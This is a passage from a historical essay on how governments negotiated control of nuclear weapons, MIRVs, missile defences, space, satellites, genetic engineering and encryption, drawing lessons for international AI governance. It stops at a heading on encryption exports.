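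At the end of December 1946, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, the vote had no practical effect, and debate continued for more than a year without result. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The test came about a year later than Bush and Conant had forecast in 1944. One American war plan had assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

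### Why the talks failed

Many accounts blame the American lead in atomic weapons for the failure of talks on international control. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the Baruch Plan asked it to give up both at once. The Soviet delegation argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its atomic monopoly to coerce others, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The lead also made Americans less eager for a deal. Officials who expected the lead to last a decade saw little urgency in preventing an arms race, and many thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe as the US Army sent its soldiers home.

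The American lead explains why the American terms were so lopsided, but it was not the only obstacle to agreement. After the lead ended in 1949, the United States and the Soviet Union both built hydrogen bombs, and they accepted no limit on their own nuclear activities until 1963.

Stalin may have been unwilling to accept any terms. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government wanted to pursue its policies without outside control. Holloway concludes that Stalin's offers of inspection do not show that he thought agreement possible or desirable, since it made sense to offer a coherent alternative while criticising the American plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that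 Stalin understood Truman would not give up his, so the remark supports both this explanation and the one about the American lead.

Chace disagrees, arguing in the essay on Omnilogy that if Washington had followed Stimson and Acheson's approach, the two powers "might well have reached an agreement" that checked the spread of nuclear weapons. Nobody can rule this out, because the United States never fully tried it, and historians know much less about Soviet thinking than about American. But when Stimson made his proposal in September 1945, Stalin had just started his own programme. For Chace to be right, Stalin would have had to stop it in exchange for promises from a country that already had the bomb.

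A dispute over inspection could have prevented an agreement even if governments wanted one. An inspection system thorough enough to reassure one country may reveal enough to endanger the other. The Soviet Union faced this danger in 1946, because inspectors would have located its mines and laboratories, and only the United States had atomic bombs to drop on them. American generals including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, often a pacifist, suggested threatening war. The American lead therefore made inspection riskier, so it is hard to separate the lead from the inspection dispute as explanations for the lack of an agreement.

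By 1948 Soviet diplomats no longer demanded that a ban come before controls and offered to have both start together. They still refused to let an agency act against violators by majority vote, because the United States and its friends would have had the majority. This suggests that the Soviet government objected to who would run the inspections at least as much as to inspection itself.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They doubt that better diplomacy would have changed the result, and think it would have taken a much larger change, such as Stalin's early death, Soviet acceptance of junior status, or rough equality in both conventional and nuclear forces. Their judgement fits the evidence better than any single cause does. Judged by who made offers and who refused them, neither government was the only obstacle, because each proposed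 a treaty that required the other to take the main risk first.

### What researchers take from this for AI

The Baruch Plan's failure had more than one sufficient cause, which limits what anyone can learn from it. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the plan that rivals will reject AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage. They may well be right, but the case is not evidence that a fairer proposal would have succeeded, since Stalin might have refused that too.

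Hatz's review finds that many researchers use nuclear history in ways that do not depend on AI resembling a bomb. They take from it a vocabulary for discussing deterrence and arms races, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. Ord argues that since even the Manhattan Project's security could not stop Soviet spying, a leading AI project should expect rivals to be close behind, leaving it little extra time for last-minute safety work. His lesson is easier to check because it relies on something that happened rather than on a treaty that failed.

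Zaidi and Dafoe note that the main differences between nuclear weapons and AI include the leading role of private companies in AI and the greater ease of detecting nuclear tests from abroad than progress in AI. They also point out that once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. If so, rivals in AI may never reach a stage at which they can stop without losing much, and that kind of stability helped make later nuclear agreements possible.

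Vermeer thinks a broad international structure like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, but would not suit AI that is cheap and easy to copy. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends looking beyond treaties to the expert networks and reciprocal steps that reduced nuclear risks. He cautions that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programmes were.

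### Agreements after the monopoly

The next attempt was much less ambitious. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an agency to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy. The Soviet Union was sceptical but joined the negotiations, partly because it did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear power worldwide. It also backed India and other developing countries when they resisted safeguards, the checks meant to stop governments from diverting civilian material into weapons.

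The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It mostly checks plants that others own, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal authority would have owned the dangerous plants itself. The IAEA also placed no limit on American or Soviet bombs. Even so, proposals for a similar body for AI usually start from the IAEA. Eisenhower's programme to share civilian technology probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, according to a study that Vermeer cites, but it also produced many of the tools that governments now use to slow that spread.

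In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections inside each other's territory. Each could detect most of the banned tests from outside, so the first treaty to restrict the rivals' own nuclear activities needed no foreign inspectors. This is strong evidence that disagreement over inspection had been a real obstacle in 1946.

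For atomic weapons, the three dates are 1942 for Army control, 1945 for the bomb and 1963 for the test ban. In 1963 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but unlike during the American monopoly, each country could do the other terrible damage. The case therefore supports the idea that agreement requires mutual vulnerability, but not that it requires equal arsenals.

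By then both governments also had a reason to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. France had tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had tested by 1967 keep their weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards, in return for access to civilian technology and a promise by the five to negotiate on disarmament.

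Kennedy's forecast did not come true. Vermeer counts ten countries that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. The treaty probably contributed, although American protection also gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little under the treaty, because it protected their shared lead over everyone else. They first agreed to limit their own nuclear missiles in 1972.

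## Missiles and space, 1957 to 1979

The missile agreement of 1972 capped each superpower's launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim them separately, and President Richard Nixon kept that technology out of the agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own version five years after the first American test. The two governments had agreed sooner on space, signing a treaty in 1967 against weapons that neither had deployed there. By then the United States was using its lead in communication satellites to set the rules for its partners.

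### Several warheads on one missile

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. Early missiles carried one warhead each, while a missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several. After the main rocket burns out, a small manoeuvring stage releases the warheads one at a time, each on course for a different target.

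MIRVs made it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads per silo because some fail or miss. With one warhead per missile, a country that fires everything destroys about 500 enemy missiles and has none left. With three per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 by firing 667 and keep 333. Submarines at sea would survive, so neither country could expect to escape retaliation, but in a crisis each would have a reason to fire its land-based missiles before it lost them.

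President Lyndon Johnson authorised the American programme to develop multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) in January 1965. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based largely on declassified American records, attributes the decision to MIRVs' ability to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was starting to build and to add firepower cheaply. The first flight test took place on 16 August 1968.

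A ban on missiles with multiple warheads could be verified only if it took effect before a country finished testing them. Radar and satellites could detect flight tests from outside a country. Once a country had finished testing, only an inspector at the silo could tell how many warheads a missile carried, and the Soviet government refused to admit inspectors.

Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to ban MIRVs but kept quiet to avoid a fight with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces. The Chiefs approved a position for arms talks only after the first MIRV test. Washington and Moscow planned to announce the talks on 21 August 1968, but Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia that day and the United States postponed the talks, according to the National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control*.

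Nixon took office in January 1969. That June Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were, with no MIRVs and no missile defences. The United States had flown only seven MIRV tests by then and planned 21 more over the next year. Smith's agency calculated that if the Soviet Union put eight warheads on each of 400 heavy missiles, it would have 3,200 to aim at American silos. Smith warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had already told him that a pause in testing would limit his options. Nixon forbade Smith to put the idea to the Soviets, and nobody knows whether they would have accepted it.

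### The proposals of 1970

In March 1970 Nixon asked for four possible negotiating positions, only one of which included a ban on MIRVs (*National Security Decision Memorandum 49*). The State Department's arms control staff wanted that one. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a memo to the department's second-ranking official, Spiers (1970) argued that a MIRV ban with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. For the time being, he asked only that the delegation keep the option open and find out what the Soviets thought.

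The Senate also wanted restraint and voted 72 to 6 for an immediate halt to deploying strategic weapons. The United States therefore opened the April talks in Vienna by offering to ban MIRVs, but Kieninger thinks the White House chose its terms because Moscow would refuse them. The United States proposed to ban testing and deployment but allow production, with inspectors sent to missile sites. The Soviet delegation proposed to ban production and deployment but allow testing, without inspectors.

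Under the American version, the United States could stockpile a weapon it had largely tested, while the Soviet Union could never test one. The Soviet version would have let Soviet engineers catch up on testing, and Washington could not have confirmed that production had stopped. Both would have banned deployment, so a compromise was conceivable. In a document that the National Security Archive has published, Nixon's outside advisers on arms control suggested accepting the Soviet proposal and adding a ban on flight tests, which they believed American intelligence could monitor without inspectors.

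The White House did not take up the idea. The United States finished its main tests that summer and began deploying MIRVs on its Minuteman III missiles. After that, a ban on testing alone would have kept the Soviet Union from catching up, so only a complete ban could interest Moscow.

Kissinger later said that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban on MIRVs. In Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* he also explained that MIRVs were the only funded strategic programme that could answer the rapid Soviet missile build-up, and that his colleagues had doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones. His point about funding is reasonable, but his claim about hints is hard to accept, because Nixon had denied the American delegation the authority even to explore Soviet views on MIRVs at the first talks in Helsinki in late 1969. The Soviet delegation never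 raised the subject there either. The United States clearly refused to give up its lead, but this does not show that the Soviet Union would have signed a ban.

### Soviet MIRVs and American regret

The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended this to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, by pointing out that the United States had about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700. Kissinger told senators that this lead would last for the agreement's five years even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

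The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them within about two years. Kissinger had become alarmed before the tests began. That spring, his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* gave Nixon three options for limiting MIRVs, two of which would have left the Soviet Union with none on its land-based missiles. In May he proposed such a freeze to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, who flatly rejected it. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

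When Kissinger tried in March 1974 to trade a Soviet advantage in missiles for an American one in MIRVs, Brezhnev insisted on equal numbers. In November he and President Gerald Ford settled in Vladivostok on 1,320 MIRV launchers each, a limit so high that both could keep building for years. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept that figure and capped the number of warheads per missile. The US Senate never approved the treaty, but both governments roughly observed its limits until 1986.

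Once the superpowers were equal, they could negotiate a limit on MIRVs, but by then neither would give them up. They did not sign a limit on total strategic warheads until 1991, and it came into force in 1994, 26 years after the first MIRV test.

Soon after Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully." Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, disputes this in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), arguing that everyone involved knew what would follow. The 1969 estimate of 3,200 Soviet warheads, which Kissinger's own staff had sent him, supports Krepon's argument.

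Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defence, defended the decision in 1985, writing that MIRVs were the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up when many in Congress were hostile to military spending. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, thought the refusal to ban them had damaged American security, but doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept a ban and then persuaded Moscow to agree. Hyland's view best allows for the uncertainty about whether a ban was achievable. American leaders gave up a chance of a ban for a lead that lasted about five years, and they had good estimates of the consequences when they did so.

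### Greenwood's claim and the limit on missile defences

In 1986 Ted Greenwood, a political scientist who had written a history of the MIRV programme, argued that no arms control agreement had ever inhibited a technological change that the United States "both actually wanted to pursue" when it signed and could have pursued while the agreement lasted. He allowed one possible exception on the Soviet side, the SALT II limit on adding warheads to existing missiles. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, quotes Greenwood's claim as evidence that arms control has had little effect.

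MIRVs fit the rule, because Washington wanted them and the 1972 agreement did not limit them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day, is harder to reconcile with it. The Pentagon had wanted twelve sites for shooting down incoming missiles, but the treaty limited each country to two, and a 1974 amendment reduced that to one.

The twelve-site plan, called Safeguard, used radars to guide nuclear-armed interceptors towards incoming warheads. Many scientists doubted it would work. The radars were easy to destroy, decoys could confuse them, and an attacker could add warheads for less than it would cost the defender to stop them. Almost everyone agreed that Safeguard could not protect cities from a heavy Soviet attack. In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over funding its first phase, and the vice president broke the tie.

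Congress then changed what the Pentagon asked for in the talks. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a study of the treaty's origins, finds that by autumn 1969 Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had concluded that Congress would not fund twelve sites soon. They began to favour a strict limit on sites, which would hold the Soviet Union to the few that Congress would allow the United States. The Soviets accepted a low limit in principle as soon as the American delegation proposed it in April 1970.

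Laird and Packard still wanted the larger system. In January 1970 Packard called full authorisation of the second phase a matter of "the utmost importance", according to Kissinger's (1970) *FY 71 Safeguard ABM Deployment Decision*. A State Department briefing from that month, Spiers's (1970) *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD*, shows that the Pentagon asked the administration to recommit to all twelve sites. After signs that the Senate might fund the defence of missile silos, the Pentagon tried to reopen the terms, asking for four American sites to one Soviet site and later for thousands of small interceptors beside the silos. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equality.

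Greenwood's rule holds in this case only on a narrow reading. Silos were technically much easier to defend than cities, because a silo defense could still serve its purpose if some warheads got through. The Pentagon wanted such a defense when Nixon signed the treaty that ruled it out. But the U.S. government as a whole had not settled on wanting one, since the State Department opposed it and nobody could be sure that Congress would pay for it.

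The treaty also restrained deployment more than research. It banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, but the Pentagon won the right to test fixed systems and continue laboratory work on more exotic ones. Greenwood made a similar point in 1990 about the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. He thought it was significant because it stopped one use of a known technology, although it did not stop technological development.

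*Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by Kissinger's office for that year's summit, predicted that critics would call the permitted missile defence "worthless" and the one around Washington useless. The United States built only one site, in North Dakota, and had shut it by 1975 because a single site had little military value.

Greenwood also counts only what a government wants when it signs an agreement, although the agreement is supposed to bind it after it changes its mind. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop space-based defences and had to argue over what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. The treaty slowed that work for a time. The Pentagon and White House staff had insisted on a withdrawal clause over Soviet objections, and President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that he would use it, after the treaty's limit had lasted almost thirty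 years. In *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Acton (2021) blames this decision for a new arms race.

Neither country had a clear lead in missile defence. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow, but Laird and Packard expected American computers and electronics to produce a better system eventually. Both governments therefore had reason to fear an open race, which would also be expensive for each of them. This made it much easier to agree on an equal limit for defences than for MIRVs.

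### The Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty came into force in October 1967, 21 months before anyone walked on the Moon. Its members promised not to put nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. They also agreed not to build military bases, test weapons or claim territory on the Moon.

Both superpowers landed small unmanned craft on the Moon in 1966, but neither could have built a base there. In 1959 the US Army had proposed a lunar outpost for about a dozen soldiers. An orbiting bomb was feasible by the early 1960s, but it would have been a poor weapon. It would have passed over any given target only at certain times and been harder to control and aim than a missile in a silo.

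Scoville (1977), who had worked on weapons intelligence at the CIA and later on arms control, thought the two governments reached agreement because neither really wanted the weapons it was giving up. He also credited the treaty with ending design studies, since almost every aerospace group was proposing some fanciful scheme in the mid-1960s. Giving up the weapons was still somewhat difficult, because Johnson had to push the treaty through against resistance from the military.

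On 27 January 1967, when diplomats signed the treaty banning territorial claims in space, nobody knew which country would reach the Moon first. That evening a fire during a ground test killed three American astronauts and set their programme back. A government that might lose the race had good reason to want a rule preventing the winner from claiming land. This probably made the ban easier to accept than it would have been after the American landing in 1969.

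The Soviet Union and the United States both made concessions in negotiating the Outer Space Treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to allow only states to operate in space. The United States had just chartered a private satellite company and refused, and the treaty allows companies to operate if their governments authorise and supervise them. The Soviet Union also dropped a demand for equal access to tracking stations in other countries. The United States first proposed a treaty covering only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but accepted a Soviet draft that included orbit. It also wanted access at all times to any installation on the Moon, but accepted visits with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis.

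Neither country gave up anything it was using. Missiles could still pass through space on the way to their targets, and spy satellites remained legal. The ban also did not cover the one orbital weapon that a government wanted. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that would put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit. McNamara announced this in November 1967 and said it did not break the treaty, because the warhead would not go all the way round.

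Inspection under the Outer Space Treaty caused little trouble, partly because there was nothing to inspect. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) describe the treaty as requiring members to let others view launches and visit lunar facilities, but the text only obliges governments to consider requests to view launches. Lamberth and Scharre also point out that Cold War agreements were easier to reach because only two powers had to accept them before others followed.

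*Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020) is more hopeful, arguing that the treaty succeeded because its drafters did not wait until they could predict every problem, and that people working on AI should learn from this. Harding is right that a short, early agreement can outlast the circumstances that produced it. But the treaty's success is weak evidence that rivals would give up an AI capability early, because they would probably want that capability much more than a bomb on the Moon. The ban on claiming lunar territory is a better model, since it settled the question of ownership while both sides could still imagine losing out.

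### Comsat and Intelsat

Communication satellites were valuable from the start, and a private company led their early development. In July 1962 the American telephone company AT&T launched Telstar, which carried live television across the Atlantic. AT&T built the satellite but had to pay NASA, the US space agency, for the rocket. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, finds this mixture of dependence and conflict between states and firms in several strategic technologies. She says the commercial phase of American aerospace began in 1992, but AT&T was ready to sell satellite services thirty years earlier.

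Congress did not want to give AT&T another monopoly. Some liberal senators wanted public ownership because taxpayers had funded the rockets and much of the research. They filibustered until the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time since 1927. That August, President John F. Kennedy signed the law creating the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Telephone companies could own up to half of it, and the public bought the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors and supervised its dealings with foreign governments. Like RCA, Comsat was a private company with a public purpose, but this time the government wrote the arrangement into law.

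As with ocean radio, Comsat needed partners at the far end of each link. In Europe these were the state telephone and postal monopolies, which negotiated as a group but needed American satellites and rockets more than Comsat needed them. In August 1964 the United States and ten other countries set up a joint system, later called Intelsat. Shares depended on expected traffic, which gave Comsat 61% at the start, and it was guaranteed never to fall below half. Comsat also managed the system, and most of the money for satellites went to American manufacturers.

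The partners accepted these terms in a provisional 1964 agreement, which set a date for negotiating a permanent one. In 1965 President Johnson approved a US policy of withholding technology and launches from foreign communication satellites that might compete with Intelsat.

The first Intelsat satellite went into service in 1965. By 1969, when governments opened talks on permanent terms, dozens of countries had joined and most wanted a larger say. The agreements of 1971, which took effect in 1973, gave every member government a vote in an assembly and limited any one country to 40% of the votes on the board. An international staff would replace Comsat as manager by the end of the decade. Members could also set up regional systems after consulting Intelsat about the economic harm these might do.

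The shrinking American lead only partly explains this concession. European companies had learned to build satellites, but the rocket that European governments were developing together kept failing, so the United States still controlled the launches. The agreement's expiry date also forced Washington to bargain again with its partners, who were now more numerous and experienced, and whose traffic it needed for a single global system. By signing while it was ahead, the United States had gained several years of control, but its partners had made sure that it could not keep those terms permanently.

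The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, where voting by traffic would have given it a tiny share of the votes. In 1971 it founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, with eight other communist countries. Intelsat was therefore an agreement among partners and does not count as international governance. The rivals did agree on how to limit radio interference, a problem they shared. At a conference in Geneva in 1963 they set aside radio frequencies for satellites. Those rules, the first agreement among rivals on communication satellites, took effect in January 1965, less than three years after Telstar and the Comsat law of 1962. As with Marconi's stations, interference led rivals to an agreement that did not settle their commercial competition.

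American control of launches also encouraged European governments to build a competing launcher. France and West Germany had built a communication satellite called Symphonie, and after their own rocket failed they asked the United States to launch it. Washington agreed on condition that Symphonie did not compete commercially with Intelsat, and it went up on an American rocket in December 1974. By then European governments had decided to build Ariane, partly so that they would not have to ask the United States again. Ariane first flew in December 1979.

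## Genetic engineering, encryption and commercial satellites, 1973 to 2014

Americans led the world in genetic engineering, civilian encryption and commercial satellites, but the US government never took over any of the three. It influenced genetic engineering through rules attached to research grants, and other countries, including communist ones, adopted similar rules without a treaty. It relied on secrecy orders and export controls for encryption and satellites, but eventually loosened the controls after foreign companies supplied what American ones could not and American companies complained of lost sales.

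### The moratorium and the NIH guidelines

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues in California joined pieces of DNA from different sources and put them into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the new genes as it multiplied. Scientists hoped to use this technique, called recombinant DNA, to make insulin in bacteria. But some of the people using it worried that, because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, an altered strain could carry genes for toxins or tumours out of the laboratory.

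Scientists acted before the government did. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and several colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed this voluntary moratorium, the first in the history of science. Some Europeans were suspicious. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Zürich biologist who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans would probably go on exploring the technique while keeping others out.

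In February 1975 about 150 scientists, nearly a third of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most agreed that genetic engineering research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned this principle into guidelines. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment. The lowest level required only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

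NIH's guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations (NIH, 1976), but they bound only its own laboratories and those it funded. A university that broke them could lose its grants, a serious threat because NIH funded most of the research. Companies faced no such penalty. When about 30 industry representatives met NIH's director in June 1976, they hesitated to commit to the guidelines, mainly because they wanted to protect trade secrets.

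The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found in 1981 that industry complied voluntarily with the recombinant DNA guidelines. The Department of Commerce's *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* also stated that the guidelines had no legal effect on private research or on anyone abroad. These reports from the time contradict the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, which states that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines.

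### Why Congress passed no law

The government considered going further. In his *Summary Statement* to a Senate subcommittee, NIH director Fredrickson (1977) reported that no existing law clearly covered all the research. A committee of federal agencies that he chaired wanted to license laboratories and register their projects. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none became law.

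The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. NIH broadened its advisory committee, which answered some critics. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter bills. And new evidence suggested that they had overestimated the danger. Tests indicated that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safe, and infectious-disease experts who met in June 1977 found the alleged hazards unsubstantiated. NIH repeatedly relaxed its guidelines, and by the end of 1980 about 97% of permitted experiments needed no federal registration or review.

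The US government had little reason to want ownership of recombinant DNA research. People feared a laboratory accident rather than a rival's weapon, and NIH could attach conditions to money it was already spending. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the armed forces had no offensive programme to protect. The Defense Department at first reserved the right to depart from the NIH guidelines for national security, but it had no recombinant DNA projects at the time and later dropped the exception.

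### How the guidelines spread

By July 1979, 28 countries had their own guidelines for recombinant DNA research or were using another country's, according to an international survey that the Office of Technology Assessment summarised. The Soviet Union had drafted its own, Hungary and Poland had adapted the American guidelines, and East Germany had drawn on American, British and Dutch ones. Hungary and the Soviet Union gave theirs the force of law, which the United States had not done.

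NIH made it easier for other countries to copy its guidelines by sending them to foreign embassies and having an official brief organisations in Geneva. In western Europe, the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of scientists, did much of the work of persuading countries to adopt them. EMBO's advisory committee proposed adopting the American guidelines in February 1976, before NIH had finished them. Cassata and de Chadarevian explain that the committee saw no point in writing a separate European set, because European estimates of the risk would also rest on conjecture. Several smaller countries were waiting for the committee's advice. Britain instead wrote its own code, under which a national board judged experiments case by case.

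Governments also had reason to adopt safety rules even if other countries cheated, because a careless laboratory endangered its own workers and neighbours first. Inspection therefore mattered much less than it does in arms control. In November 1977 the American committee of federal agencies concluded that no treaty was necessary.

Scientific competition kept the rules similar and pushed them towards leniency, because no country wanted stricter rules than its rivals had. In late 1977 EMBO's committee argued that NIH required too much containment for experiments with viral DNA. French regulators approved one such experiment at a containment level below the American minimum, and *The New York Times* reported that Europeans were doing work still barred in the United States. A joint workshop in England in January 1978 concluded that cloning viral DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself,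 and NIH then relaxed its rules.

EMBO tested cloned DNA from a mouse virus and found that none of it was more infective than the virus's own DNA. But European scientists had been pressing for looser rules before the experiment was finished, partly to avoid falling behind. If the early fears about cloned DNA had been right, that pressure would have been dangerous.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

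The United States and the Soviet Union did agree on one related treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Diplomats had finished it in 1972, before anyone had cloned a gene. The treaty text, published by the U.S. Department of State with a history of the negotiations, bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban applies "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covered genetically engineered weapons without mentioning the technique.

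Banning the technique would have made little sense, since the same microbes and equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The convention also requires its members to help one another use biology for peaceful purposes. In 1982 NIH's advisory committee decided not to add a ban on weapons work to its guidelines because it thought the convention already covered such work (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

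Nixon had given up American biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet concession. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, then accepted one on biological weapons alone in March 1971. The convention provided for complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but not for routine inspections. The Soviet Union then built a huge secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992. A rule that depends on the purpose of the work is hard to verify, because a weapons laboratory can look like a medical one.

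Genetic engineering dates from 1973, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for it in 1976. No international agreement limits the technique itself. The Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, regulates trade in living modified organisms, but the United States has not joined it.

### Warning letters and secrecy orders

With encryption, by contrast, governments already controlled most of the expertise. In the United States it belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Two people normally had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described a way to avoid this, in which each person could publish one key that anyone could use to encrypt a message to them, and keep secret a different key that decrypted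 it. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a practical method the next year.

British government mathematicians had discovered much the same ideas a few years earlier and kept them secret until 1997, but this did not stop the Americans from working them out independently. The NSA also regarded the Stanford technique as classified, but Diffie and Hellman had never had access to classified work, so they had no government secrets to protect.

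In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he warned that some of its members' discussions and publications might break export rules. The institute went ahead with a symposium that autumn. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers, so that the presenters would have their universities' backing in any legal dispute. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that the government took no action, and that the Senate committee found Meyer had written on his own initiative.

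A 1951 law lets the US government forbid inventors to disclose what they are trying to patent. In the spring of 1978, the government issued secrecy orders under this law to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, for an encryption device, and to Carl Nicolai's group for a speech scrambler.

The NSA was divided over Nicolai's case. An internal history quoted in Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) shows that its research and communications-security staff opposed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The agency's intelligence-gathering side wanted the order anyway. Nicolai's group took its story to the journal *Science*, as Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts, and the government lifted both orders within months.

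Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought researchers' cooperation. In 1981 a panel of academics and NSA representatives recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, who sat on the panel, dissented. Many researchers took part and the agency asked for few changes, but the system worked only if everyone cooperated. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. Someone passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

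### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s companies wanted strong encryption for telephones and online business, and the police feared losing the ability to tap calls. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip called Clipper that would encrypt calls but allow the government to decrypt them. Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. During a call the chip also transmitted a block of data that identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves of the permanent key, use them to recover the call's key, and listen.

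The administration made Clipper voluntary and hoped that large government orders would establish it as a standard. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a telephone that the US government could tap, and American buyers could choose other products. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked the data block with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until a false one passed the check, which took less than an hour on average, and then make an encrypted call that the police could not unlock. Few people bought the telephones, and the plan had failed by 1996.

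### Encryption exports

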